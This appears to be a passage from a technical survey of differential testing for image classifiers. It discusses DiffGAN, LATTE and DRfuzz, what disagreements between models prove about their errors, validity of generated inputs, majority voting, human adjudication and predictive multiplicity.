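DiffGAN starts with 100 latent vectors of 100 numbers each, drawn at random between −1 and 1. In each generation, the generator turns the vectors into images and both classifiers label them. DiffGAN archives every input on which they disagree. It then mixes pairs of vectors, adds small random changes to some of the results, and selects the vectors for the next generation. The search continues until time runs out.

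Two fitness functions guide the selection, and for both of them higher is better. The first measures divergence. If *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the lists of class confidences from the two classifiers, the divergence is:

- √(Σ(*Y*₁[*c*] − *Y*₂[*c*])²) + 1, if the classifiers give different answers
- √(Σ(*Y*₁[*c*] − *Y*₂[*c*])²), if they give the same answer

The sums run over all the classes *c*. The added 1 is necessary because confidences can differ widely without changing the answer. For example, if one classifier gives three classes the confidences 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on an image, and the other gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, both choose the first class, but the distance is 0.49. On another image, the confidences are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 from one classifier and 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 from the other. The answers differ, but the distance is only 0.07. Adding 1 raises this triggering input's score to 1.07,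 so it ranks first.

The bonus is always large enough because the distance between two lists with the same highest class is below 1. Unlike SINVAD's function, this one also ranks images on which the classifiers agree, so it can guide the search toward a first disagreement.

The second function measures diversity, so that the archive does not fill with near-copies. Because comparing each new image with every stored one would take too long, DiffGAN groups similar triggering inputs into clusters and picks one representative of each. The diversity of a new image is its cosine distance to the nearest representative, calculated from the pixels. Multiplying every pixel by the same factor does not change this distance, so it does not make an image count as more diverse.

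### Non-dominated sorting

An image can score well on one objective and badly on the other. A tester could add the two scores, but would then have to decide how much weight to give diversity relative to divergence. NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, avoids this decision by ranking candidates by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

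Suppose four images have these scores:

| Image | Divergence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| D | 1.05 | 0.08 |

A has the highest divergence and C the highest diversity. B falls between them on both scores. None of these three dominates another, so they form the first front. A and B both dominate D, which falls into the second front. NSGA-II fills the next generation front by front. When a front is too large for the remaining places, it favours candidates whose scores lie far from those of their neighbours, which keeps a range of trade-offs between divergence and diversity in the population.

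The search keeps C even though the classifiers agree on it. This may be useful because an unusual image can lead the search to a region of disagreement not yet in the archive.

### Triggering inputs per hour

The experiments covered four pairs of classifiers for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories. For each dataset, one pair differed in architecture, one in training images, one in the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and one in training settings such as the number of epochs.

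Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DiffGAN with DRfuzz, a black-box tool designed to find regressions between versions of a network by applying mutation rules to seed images. They changed DRfuzz to keep every input on which two classifiers disagreed. They ran both tools three times on each pair of classifiers, with budgets of one, two and three hours. The table gives the average number of triggering inputs per run for the shortest and longest budgets.

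| Pair | Accuracy of the two classifiers | DRfuzz, 1 and 3 hours | DiffGAN, 1 and 3 hours | DiffGAN relative to DRfuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, architecture | 99.26%, 99.50% | 1,231 and 4,563 | 5,028 and 10,518 | 4.1 and 2.3 times |
| MNIST, training images | 99.09%, 99.55% | 1,529 and 4,773 | 4,340 and 7,089 | 2.8 and 1.5 times |
| MNIST, optimiser | 97.04%, 98.93% | 3,355 and 10,198 | 7,397 and 15,543 | 2.2 and 1.5 times |
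| MNIST, settings | 98.85%, 99.33% | 1,180 and 3,596 | 5,643 and 13,388 | 4.8 and 3.7 times |
| CIFAR-10, architecture | 83.38%, 85.71% | 34,510 and 63,663 | 80,842 and 198,807 | 2.3 and 3.1 times |
| CIFAR-10, training images | 93.02%, 93.27% | 7,052 and 19,821 | 62,353 and 165,041 | 8.8 and 8.3 times |
| CIFAR-10, optimiser | 89.10%, 92.78% | 9,670 and 33,396 | 66,080 and 213,774 | 6.8 and 6.4 times |
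| CIFAR-10, settings | 80.85%, 83.38% | 23,523 and 63,154 | 74,530 and 227,665 | 3.2 and 3.6 times |

Across all eight pairs and three budgets, DiffGAN found 4.0 times as many triggering inputs on average. The ratio ranged from 1.5 to 8.8, averaging 2.7 on MNIST and 5.3 on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the first MNIST pair disagreed on only 82 of the 10,000 ordinary test images.

DiffGAN's lead over DRfuzz was smaller after three hours than after one on all four MNIST pairs, because DiffGAN slowed down while DRfuzz found inputs at a steady or rising rate. A longer budget might narrow the gap further, at least on MNIST. The comparison also covers only one other tool, which was designed for a different purpose. Aghababaeyan and colleagues left out DFlare, another black-box tool, because it stops after finding one input per seed that triggers a disagreement.

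Labeling 80,000 images is impractical, so the variety of the triggering inputs matters more than their number. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also ran the search with each fitness function alone to see what it contributed. On the first CIFAR-10 pair, the search found 109,146 triggering inputs with the divergence function alone and 14,538 with the diversity function alone. With both, it found 80,700, about a quarter fewer than with divergence alone.

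In return, the combined search found much more varied inputs. Geometric diversity, the measure used, represents each image by a list of features from another network and calculates the volume that the lists span. The combined search scored 2,397, against 739 for divergence alone and 2,656 for diversity alone. The second CIFAR-10 pair showed nearly the same pattern. These scores are better evidence than DeepXplore had for its coverage term, because they compare the triggering inputs with one another rather than with their seeds. But they measure how different the images look, and two images that look different may expose the same fault.

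### Validity filters and human ratings

A generator can produce shapes that belong to no class, and the diversity function may favour them because a malformed digit differs from everything in the archive. DiffGAN therefore applies two filters after the search. The first removes images that the discriminator classifies as unrealistic. This filter would be weak if the generator were very good, because the discriminator could no longer tell generated images from real ones.

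The second filter compares each generated image with the most similar real image using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which covers brightness, contrast and structure. It discards images that score below 40%. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose this threshold after labelling 1,000 generated images by hand and finding that the invalid ones scored below it. They acknowledge that the filter may also remove some valid images. These are likely to be the ones least like existing data, which a tester might most want to see.

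Three evaluators then rated samples of 364 to 384 triggering inputs per tool and pair, without knowing which tool had made them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the three accepted it.

| Pair | Share valid, DiffGAN | Share valid, DRfuzz |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, architecture | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| MNIST, training images | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MNIST, optimiser | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, settings | 0.81 | 0.75 |
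| CIFAR-10, architecture | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, training images | 0.71 | 0.58 |

DiffGAN did better on every pair, though the difference on the second is well within the margin of error. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report a very small *p*-value for the overall difference, but they calculated it from thousands of resampled ratios. Resampling does not create new observations, so the confidence intervals for the separate pairs are a better guide. Multiplying the two-hour counts for the first MNIST pair by the shares gives an estimate of about 6,800 valid triggering inputs from DiffGAN and 2,400 from DRfuzz.

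Even after filtering, between 9% and 29% of DiffGAN's images were invalid. The figure also depends on who rates the images. In a separate experiment, a labelling company examined 1,200 triggering inputs per tool for each MNIST pair, taken from the one-hour runs. It rejected between 3 and 34 of DiffGAN's images (less than 3%) and between 21 and 121 of DRfuzz's. Both sets of raters preferred DiffGAN's images, but they evidently applied very different standards to badly drawn digits.

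### LATTE: one step towards another class

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the evolutionary search with a single calculation. Their tool, LATTE, pairs each seed with an anchor, a real image from a different class, and moves the seed's latent vector part of the way towards the anchor's. For two classifiers it works as follows:

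1. Choose a seed to which both classifiers give the same answer.
2. Choose another class at random, and choose an anchor from that class.
3. Encode both images.
4. Divide the line between the two latent vectors into ten equal parts, and move three parts along it from the seed.
5. Replace each piece of the resulting vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook, that the generative model learnt during training.
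6. Decode the result into an image and check whether the classifiers disagree.

If two of the numbers in the seed's vector are 0.2 and 1.0, and the corresponding numbers in the anchor's are 1.2 and 0.0, the fourth step gives 0.5 and 0.7. The codebook step keeps the result close to combinations that the decoder can turn into a plausible image. This kind of model is called a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, and the one in the main experiments had 512 codebook entries.

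The distance was a compromise because, in trials with one to five parts, moving further produced more disagreements but also images less like the seed. LATTE uses the classifiers only to choose seeds and check the results, so it requires only their predicted classes. SINVAD and DiffGAN also require the class confidences. If a service returned only the predicted class, DiffGAN's divergence function could show that two classifiers differed but not that they were getting closer to differing.

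Duan and colleagues generated 10,000 images with each of three tools and counted how many made two classifiers disagree. One of the tools, CIT4DNN, systematically tries combinations of latent values.

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| FashionMNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

These are averages over ten runs. Every tool took less than 15 seconds to produce and check its 10,000 images, not counting the time to train the generative model.

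The comparison does not isolate the effect of the anchors, because each tool used its own generative model. It also puts SINVAD at a disadvantage, because Duan and colleagues treated it as a tool for testing one model and checked for disagreements only after it had generated the images. SINVAD would probably have found more disagreements with Kang and colleagues' fitness function for two classifiers.

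The high counts need an explanation. The two SVHN classifiers had accuracies of 96.17% and 95.57%, so they could disagree on at most about 8% of ordinary test images, yet they disagreed on half of LATTE's. An image that lies 30% of the way from a 3 to an 8 may well be one that people couldn't label either. Duan and colleagues did not ask people to rate validity. They assessed plausibility with sample images and, in their tests of single models, with the distance between each generated image and its seed, as measured by a separate vision network. A small distance doesn't establish that an image is valid, because a short extra stroke can make a digit ambiguous. Encoding and decoding an image also alters it slightly, and the trials did not include seeds that were encoded and decoded without being moved, so they don't show how many disagreements this alone would cause.

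### Confusion pairs

Duan and colleagues measured the variety of triggering inputs by the classifiers' outputs instead of by pixels. If one classifier outputs 3 and the other outputs 8, the confusion pair is {3, 8}, regardless of which classifier gave which output. Confusion-pair diversity is the number of distinct pairs among the triggering inputs. With *K* classes, it can't exceed *K*(*K* − 1)/2, or 45 for ten classes.

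A tool that finds more triggering inputs will tend to cover more pairs by chance alone. Duan and colleagues therefore also compared the tools on equal numbers of triggering inputs, drawing from each tool as many as the least productive one had found on that dataset. LATTE covered the most pairs on all three datasets in both comparisons, while SINVAD's disagreements fell mostly into a few pairs.

This measure comes closer to counting kinds of error than geometric diversity does, but it is coarse, because two disagreements between 3 and 8 count once even if a gap in a stroke caused one and poor contrast caused the other. LATTE's design also partly explains the result, since it picks the anchor's class at random and so pushes every seed towards each of the other classes about equally often.

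### Small images and limited generators

Nearly all the evidence for black-box differential testing with generative models comes from datasets with ten classes and images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels. Duan and colleagues tested LATTE on ImageNet photographs, but only with one model at a time. Aghababaeyan and colleagues kept to small datasets because people had to check the generated images. They considered Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, too difficult to label reliably without experts. Human judgement therefore remains the bottleneck, even though differential testing is supposed to reduce the need for it.

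Training the generator is a smaller obstacle. It took 371 to 607 seconds in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' trials on enlarged MNIST data, and the tester has to do it only once per dataset. For large photographs, they propose using a pretrained generator but have not tested this. They also suggest ways to adapt DiffGAN to text, but note that it does not currently work on time series or on inputs that combine several kinds of data.

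A generator is also limited by the images it was trained on. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on a small sample may represent the full range of valid images poorly. If the sample contains no road scenes at night, the search is unlikely to produce one, however long it runs. The classifiers' training data may also lack night scenes, in which case those are the scenes on which they most need testing. DeepXplore's lighting rule is crude, but it can darken a daytime photograph without needing dark ones as training data.

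## What does a disagreement prove about the models?

If an input has exactly one right answer, a disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong on it. How much can be learned from disagreements about the models' error rates depends on how often the models are wrong on the same input.

### Disagreement rate and error rate

Take a set of inputs that each have one right answer. Model 1 is wrong on a share *e*₁ of them and model 2 on a share *e*₂. Both are wrong on a share *b*, and they give the same wrong answer on a share *s*, which cannot exceed *b*. The models disagree in three situations:

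- Only model 1 is wrong, which happens on a share *e*₁ − *b*.
- Only model 2 is wrong, which happens on a share *e*₂ − *b*.
- Both are wrong and give different answers, which happens on a share *b* − *s*.

Adding these shares gives the disagreement rate:

*d* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − *b* − *s*

Suppose that on 10,000 inputs model 1 makes 300 errors and model 2 makes 250. They are both wrong on 150 inputs and give the same wrong answer on 100 of those.

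| Outcome | Inputs | Do the models disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Only model 1 is wrong | 150 | yes |
| Only model 2 is wrong | 100 | yes |
| Both are wrong, with different answers | 50 | yes |
| Both are wrong, with the same answer | 100 | no |
| Both are right | 9,600 | no |

The models disagree on 300 inputs, but at least one is wrong on 400. Comparing their answers misses the other 100, where both give the same wrong answer. In general, the share of inputs with at least one error is *d* + *s*, where *d* is the share on which the models disagree and *s* is the share on which they give the same wrong answer. Comparing their answers measures only *d*.

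The formula sets a lower limit on error. Since *e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + *b* + *s*, and neither *b* nor *s* can be negative, the mean of *e*₁ and *e*₂ is at least *d*/2. In the example, this limit is 150 errors, while the true mean is 275. The limit is exact only if the models are never wrong on the same input. Agreement sets no upper limit on error, because two models that gave the same wrong answer to every input would never disagree.

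A tester who knows one model's error rate can bound the other's. The models disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong, so their error rates differ by at most the disagreement rate *d*. If model 1 is wrong on 3% of the inputs and the models disagree on 1%, model 2 is wrong on between 2% and 4%.

When labels are available to count both models' errors, the formula also bounds the number of errors they share. The first pair of MNIST classifiers in the DiffGAN experiments had accuracies of 99.26% and 99.50%, which means 74 and 50 errors on 10,000 test images. They disagreed on 82 images, so *b* + *s* corresponds to 74 + 50 − 82 = 42 images, and both classifiers were wrong on at least 21 images and at most 42.

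These rates apply only to the inputs in the set. If a search saves only inputs that trigger a disagreement, the disagreement rate on them is 100% by construction, and the mean error rate is at least 50%. Neither rate measures how often the models are wrong on ordinary inputs.

Comparing more models can prove more errors on a single input. If the most common answer comes from *m* of *n* models, at least *n* − *m* models are wrong. For example, if three models classify the same digit as a 1, a 7 and a 9, at least two of them are wrong.

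### Inputs without a single right answer

This reasoning assumes that each input has exactly one right answer. Differential testing makes that assumption less reliable because it searches for inputs near decision boundaries, where ambiguous images also tend to be. When two models disagree about a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the disagreement shows only that the answer depends on which model the tester uses.

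The assumption also fails for unrecognisable images. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast networks with ordinary software, which can check its inputs, as when a square-root function rejects a negative number. A network trained to classify animals names an animal even when given a photograph of a car. If no available answer is right, a disagreement does not show how well either network recognises animals.

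Riccio and Tonella also distinguish validity from realism, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog may look artificial but still clearly show a dog.

When outputs are continuous, the tester has to choose a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement, because two driving networks will almost never give exactly the same steering angle. Suppose that one angle is ideal and any angle within 2 degrees of it is acceptable. Outputs of 9 and 12 degrees may then both be acceptable, because the ideal angle could be 10.5. If the outputs are 9 and 14 degrees, at least one must be wrong, because no angle is within 2 degrees of both. For every disagreement to prove an error, the tolerance must be at least twice the acceptable error, which is 4 degrees in this example.

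Even a large difference between two models' outputs doesn't prove that either model is wrong if the input has two good answers. For example, a car can often pass an obstacle on either side, so one network may steer left and another right without either making a mistake.

The algorithm printed in DeepXplore checks only whether the predictions are unequal, which for steering angles would count almost every input as a disagreement. Pei and colleagues do not state how far apart two angles had to be, so their counts of triggering inputs for the driving networks are hard to interpret. The accuracies they reported for those networks, 99.91% to 99.96%, are one minus the mean squared error, not shares of correct answers, so the formula for *d* does not apply to them.

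### How many generated inputs are invalid?

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, tried to measure the problem automatically. They trained a variational autoencoder on the same images as the networks under test. Such a model reconstructs images well if they resemble its training images and poorly if they don't, so they classified an image as invalid if its reconstruction score fell below a threshold. For handwritten digits, they chose the threshold that best separated MNIST images from pictures of clothing. For house numbers, they chose the one that best separated SVHN images from photographs of animals and vehicles.

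They then ran three test generators (DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic) on four networks for each dataset. DeepConcolic adapts symbolic execution from software testing. On average, the autoencoder classified 42% of the generated tests as invalid. It rejected every image from DeepConcolic.

The share of DeepXplore's images that the autoencoder rejected depended on the rule for changing them. For all four digit networks, it rejected more than 90% of the images altered with one rectangle but less than 1% of those altered with many small patches. Of the images with changed lighting, it rejected 94% for one network, 63% for another, and less than 1% for the other two.

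Dola and colleagues warn that developers who have to sort through so many useless tests may stop using the tools. Invalid inputs also reduce the lower limit on error. If 42% of the 300 disagreements in the worked example were on invalid inputs, only 174 would prove an error, and the guaranteed minimum for the mean would fall from 150 errors to 87.

However, an unfamiliar image may still be recognisable. Riccio and Tonella compared two automatic validators, including the one from Dola and colleagues, with the judgement of 220 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used five generators to make images that one network misclassified, starting from the digit 5 or, for ImageNet, from photographs of pizza. Each generator produced 100 images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which could not handle ImageNet. Two people labelled each image or marked it as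 invalid.

The table gives the percentage of images that Dola and colleagues' autoencoder accepted, the percentage that people accepted, and the percentage of the accepted images that people still read as a 5. The figures for people exclude images whose validity the two assessors disagreed on.

| Generator | MNIST: autoencoder | MNIST: people | MNIST: still a 5 | SVHN: autoencoder | SVHN: people | SVHN: still a 5 |
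|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 35 | 81 | 92 | 51 | 77 | 79 |
| DLFuzz | 37 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 50 |
| SINVAD | 97 | 100 | 58 | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| Feature Perturbations | 90 | 99 | 54 | 99 | 81 | 46 |
| DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 93 | 0 | 61 | 9 |

On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, the autoencoder did worse than guessing. The two assessors agreed on 93 images. The autoencoder rejected 65 of the 75 that they accepted, and accepted all 18 that they rejected. Riccio and Tonella attribute the rejections to the background, which is always black in MNIST. DeepXplore can turn it grey, which makes an image unlike the training data without making the digit hard to read.

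The validators could also be too lenient. On ImageNet they accepted every image, including some from SINVAD that people described as showing no real object. The autoencoders had learnt so many small visual details from the varied photographs that they could reconstruct almost anything.

Across all datasets and generators, the validators matched the human verdict 78% of the time, despite their failures on DeepXplore's digits. Because of those failures, the 42% from Dola and colleagues is better evidence of how unusual the generated images are than of how many images people could not label. The human figures are also limited, because they cover one starting class per dataset and because Riccio and Tonella had modified DeepXplore to attack a single network. Triggering inputs from a search over several networks may be valid more or less often.

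Dola and colleagues also added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective to steer the search towards familiar images. This produced 5.6 times as many valid inputs on MNIST, and the average time to find one on the two datasets fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But they used the same autoencoder to determine which inputs were valid. Given its record on DeepXplore's digits, the new objective may partly have replaced legible images on grey backgrounds with legible images on black ones.

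### Majority voting

Even when a triggering input is valid, the tester must still find out which model is wrong. With three or more models, the easiest method is to take a vote. Pei and colleagues labelled inputs this way for retraining, but they did not test their assumption that the majority is more likely to be right.

Voting helps less than it seems to, because the tester needs it only when the models are split. Suppose three models each choose between two classes, and each is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. Over all inputs, the majority is wrong with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³, which is 2.8% if *e* is 10%. A split can arise in two ways:

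- One model is wrong and two are right, with probability 3*e*(1 − *e*)².
- Two models are wrong and one is right, with probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*).

The ratio of these probabilities is (1 − *e*) to *e*, so when the models split, the majority is right with probability 1 − *e*, or 90% here. A vote of three models on the inputs that need a label is therefore only as reliable as a single model on inputs in general.

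A majority vote among real models is less reliable if their errors tend to coincide. The apple classifiers with thresholds of 4.8, 5.2 and 5.3 centimetres disagree on every diameter between 4.8 and 5.3. From 5.0 to 5.2, two of them wrongly reject the apple and outvote the one that is right. If all diameters between 4.8 and 5.3 are equally common, the vote mislabels 40% of the inputs on which the classifiers disagree.

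DeepXplore's search also biases the majority vote toward the networks' answer to the seed, because it keeps all but one of them confident in that answer. If the search has turned a 3 into something people would read as an 8, the network that now answers 8 is right but is outvoted.

When the majority label is wrong, training on it pushes the network that was right towards the others' mistake. If the training succeeds, all the networks make the same error on that input, and comparing them no longer detects it.

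Often there is no majority at all. Two models can only tie, and three models on a ten-class task can give three different answers.

If the seed already has a label, the tester can instead assume that the altered image should keep it, but this is risky. In the table of human judgements, people still read 92% of DeepXplore's valid MNIST images as a 5, but only 9% of SINVAD's valid house numbers. If a single network classifies one of these house numbers as another digit, a tester relying on the seed's label will report an error even if the network is correct.

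Differential testing has an advantage when altering an input changes its correct label. If an image of a 5 has been altered into a clear 1 and two networks disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong, regardless of the original label. The tester needs a new label only to find out which.

### Human adjudication

The remaining option is to ask people. For the ImageNet photographs, Riccio and Tonella gave their assessors four choices instead of all 1,000 classes: the expected class, the class the network had predicted, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". A tester comparing two models could offer each model's answer, "something else" and "not recognisable". The reply would show whether model 1 is right, model 2 is right, both are wrong, or the input is invalid.

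Having people judge the images takes a lot of labour. Riccio and Tonella needed 110 surveys, each completed by two people, to judge 1,080 images. At the same rate, judging everything DiffGAN found in an hour for the first pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers would take more than 8,000 surveys and 16,000 participants.

People also disagree about whether an image is valid. For the house numbers, the two assessors reached the same verdict on only 68% to 76% of each generator's images. Riccio and Tonella discarded the rest, which include many of the borderline cases that matter most for differential testing. Both assessors accepted only 52 of DeepXplore's 100 house numbers, but those make up 77% of the images they agreed about.

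A tester who adjudicates only the disagreements can learn which model is more accurate on the whole input set and by exactly how much, though not how accurate either one is. In the worked example, people who labelled the 300 disagreements would find model 1 wrong on 200 of them and model 2 wrong on 150. The models give the same answers on the other 9,700 inputs, so they make the same number of errors there. Model 1 therefore makes 50 more errors than model 2 over the whole set, and the tester needs 300 labels instead of 10,000 to find this out.

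### Counting triggering inputs and counting faults

*TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) distinguishes a failure, an observed misbehaviour such as a wrong prediction, from a fault, the defect in the model that causes it. A valid triggering input reveals at least one failure but does not identify the fault behind it, and a single fault may cause the failures on a thousand such inputs.

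The number of triggering inputs can be much larger than the number of faults. The apple classifiers with thresholds of 4.8 and 5.3 have only two faults, one misplaced threshold in each model, but every reading the measuring instrument can give between those thresholds is a triggering input.

Something similar happens with images, which is why Pei and colleagues concede that the number of triggering inputs is a poor measure of a set of image tests. De Vita and colleagues inserted artificial faults into networks and grouped the test inputs by their features. On a dataset of road images, the inputs that exposed a given fault came from one to five groups, often just one.

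A tool's counting method can make the problem worse. BayesWarp, a tool for testing a single network, keeps altering a seed after the first success and counts every further image that changes the network's answer. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) reports that one version found about 3,829 failures on LeNet-5 from only 49 of the 100 seeds, or about 78 per successful seed.

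BayesWarp identifies the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer, then alters those parts, using a statistical model of earlier attempts to choose the next change. It records a failure whenever the answer differs from the answer to the unaltered seed image. Duan and colleagues state that these failures are violations of "decision stability" and not of semantic correctness, so the changed answers may or may not be wrong.

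Under this definition, a failure isn't necessarily an error. All the seeds were images that the network classified correctly, so a changed answer is wrong if the altered image still shows the same thing. To estimate how often it does, Duan and colleagues used another network, CLIP, to measure how similar each altered image was to its seed. High similarity makes an error more likely but doesn't prove one. For BayesWarp, 71.3% of the failures scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 means that CLIP's feature vectors for the two images point in the same direction, and 7.3% scored below 0.6. For ADAPT, an older tool, 32.4% scored at least 0.8.

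Retraining networks on 1,000 of BayesWarp's failures improved their accuracy on ordinary test images, which suggests that many of the failures pointed to real weaknesses. The improvement does not show how many of the recorded answers were wrong. Differential testing provides stronger evidence when an input has a single right answer, because at least one of the disagreeing models must be wrong. For other inputs, a disagreement, like a BayesWarp failure, is only a sign of instability, since the answer changed when another model was trained for the same task.

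## What can be learned from where and how often models disagree?

The inputs on which two models disagree can show what each has learnt. On ordinary inputs, the rate of disagreement can also estimate the models' error rate, sometimes accurately. Both uses depend on why the models disagree, because equally accurate models can differ for several reasons.

### Why equally accurate models differ

Many different models usually fit the same training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Because the held-out data cannot distinguish between these models, which one training returns may depend on something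 as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

These models can behave differently on inputs that are rare in the held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues checked this on photographs, medical images, text and patient records with stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. In all four fields, arbitrary choices such as the seed changed the stress test results but not ordinary accuracy.

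Flawed data can instead lead every model to learn the same shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks predict cancer in such photographs, so a second network trained on similar photographs would probably use them too, and the two would agree. Comparing models works better for finding shortcuts that models learn in only some training runs.

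Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how far models of similar accuracy can disagree. They start from the most accurate model and consider every competitor whose error rate is at most ε (epsilon) higher. The problem has predictive multiplicity if any of these competitors gives a conflicting prediction. They define two measures of it:

- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of inputs on which a single competitor differs from the starting model.
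- **Ambiguity** is the share of inputs on which at least one competitor differs from the starting model.

In their example, 100 points have two features, each either 0 or 1. The classifiers are linear, so each can only separate "yes" from "no" with a straight line. No straight line gets more than 75 points right, and four classifiers achieve this:

| Features | Points | Correct answer | A | B | C | D |
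|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 25 | no | no | no | no | yes (wrong) |
| 0, 1 | 25 | yes | yes | yes | no (wrong) | yes |
| 1, 0 | 25 | yes | yes | no (wrong) | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 25 | no | yes (wrong) | no | no | no |

Suppose four classifiers are each wrong on a different quarter of 100 points. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. Every point has one classifier that differs from the others, so the ambiguity is 100%. The disagreements are very informative here, because a majority vote of the four is right on every point.

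Marx and colleagues also show that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the starting model's error rate plus ε. This agrees with the formula for the disagreement rate *d*, which cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates. The maximum possible disagreement therefore falls as the models become more accurate.

The experiments on real data predicted rearrest and similar outcomes. One dataset described 5,380 people by 18 features, and the best linear classifier misclassified 32.7% of the people it was trained on. Another linear classifier, with an error rate at most one percentage point higher (ε), gave different predictions for 17% of them (the discrepancy). Counting everyone whose prediction was changed by at least one classifier within that margin raised the figure to 44% (the ambiguity). Across eight such datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

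Finding these figures required an optimisation method that searches directly for the competitors that disagree most. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 classifiers by a standard method with varied settings, they found a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. A tester who compares a handful of trained models will also see only some of the possible disagreements among equally good models. The exact figures cover only linear classifiers, but neural networks can have far more varied decision boundaries.

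### Kinds of disagreement region

Some disagreement regions contain inputs unlike the training data. Nothing in training fixed the decision boundary there, so each network extends its own boundary differently. People can judge whether such an image shows anything. Automatic measures of novelty are less reliable. For example, the autoencoder rejected legible digits on grey backgrounds. More varied training data may help if the inputs are valid, but if they are noise, the network needs a way to abstain.

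Other regions contain inputs that people also find ambiguous. The best evidence of this is that people disagree about the input or see two classes in it. Variation in a network's own answers is weaker evidence. Kang and colleagues switched off random neurons in a digit classifier and added up the standard deviations of its confidence in each class. The total was 0.75 on borderline images that SINVAD had generated and 0.14 on ordinary test images. The generated images are therefore near the network's decision boundary, but that boundary may be in the wrong place, among digits that people can read easily.

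Class confidences help to separate ambiguous inputs from those whose class the training data did not determine. Suppose one network gives an image confidences of 0.55 for "4" and 0.45 for "9", and another gives the reverse. The image is borderline for both networks. If instead one gives 0.95 to "4" and the other 0.95 to "9", the training data probably did not determine the class. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call uncertainty from ambiguous inputs aleatoric and uncertainty about the model's own reliability epistemic. Counting disagreements does not distinguish the two, because the networks answer "4" and "9" in both cases. Confidences are only a rough guide, however, since single networks are often overconfident.

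Networks can also disagree because one relies on a feature that happened to accompany a class in the training data but does not define it. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could then learn to tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera in the image.

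To test this, a tester can change only the suspected feature and see whether the answer changes, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation. If reprocessing a photograph to imitate another camera changes one network's answer but not the other's, the first network depends on the camera. A tester can also compare the inputs that trigger disagreement with those on which the networks agree. Many grey backgrounds in the first group point to a weakness only if they are less common in the second. In the polluted-data experiment with DeepXplore, the experimenters used disagreements to trace mislabelled training images, though they already knew where to look.

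Testers can use disagreement regions without knowing what causes them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues trained another model to predict from an image which of two classifiers was more likely to be right. It chose more accurately when trained on disagreement-triggering inputs from DiffGAN than on those from DRfuzz.

### Controversial stimuli

To find out which networks recognise images most like people do, Golan and colleagues synthesised "controversial stimuli", images on which two networks confidently disagree, and asked people what the images showed. Ordinary test images are little help for this comparison because accurate networks agree on nearly all of them.

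The networks were first changed to give each class a separate score between 0 and 1. The scores did not have to add up to 1, so a network could report several digits or none. It could therefore correctly answer that an image of noise contained no digit, which matters for interpreting the results.

To make network *A* see a 7 and network *B* see a 3, the search maximises the smallest of four numbers:

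min{ *A*(*x*)[7], 1 − *A*(*x*)[3], *B*(*x*)[3], 1 − *B*(*x*)[7] }

Suppose *A* scores the image 0.9 for "7" and 0.1 for "3", while *B* scores it 0.8 for "3" and 0.3 for "7". Each network contributes its score for its own target class and one minus its score for the other network's target, giving 0.9 and 0.9 for *A* and 0.8 and 0.7 for *B*. The result is the minimum, 0.7, which is below the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. Taking the minimum prevents one very confident network from making up for a less confident one. The search starts from random noise and uses gradient ascent. Unlike DeepXplore's objective, this one specifies the class that each network should choose.

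The first experiment compared nine digit models. Golan and colleagues chose 20 of the images made for each of the 36 possible pairs, 720 in total, and added 100 ordinary MNIST images. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each image, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. A model's score was the correlation between its outputs and a person's ratings, averaged over the participants.

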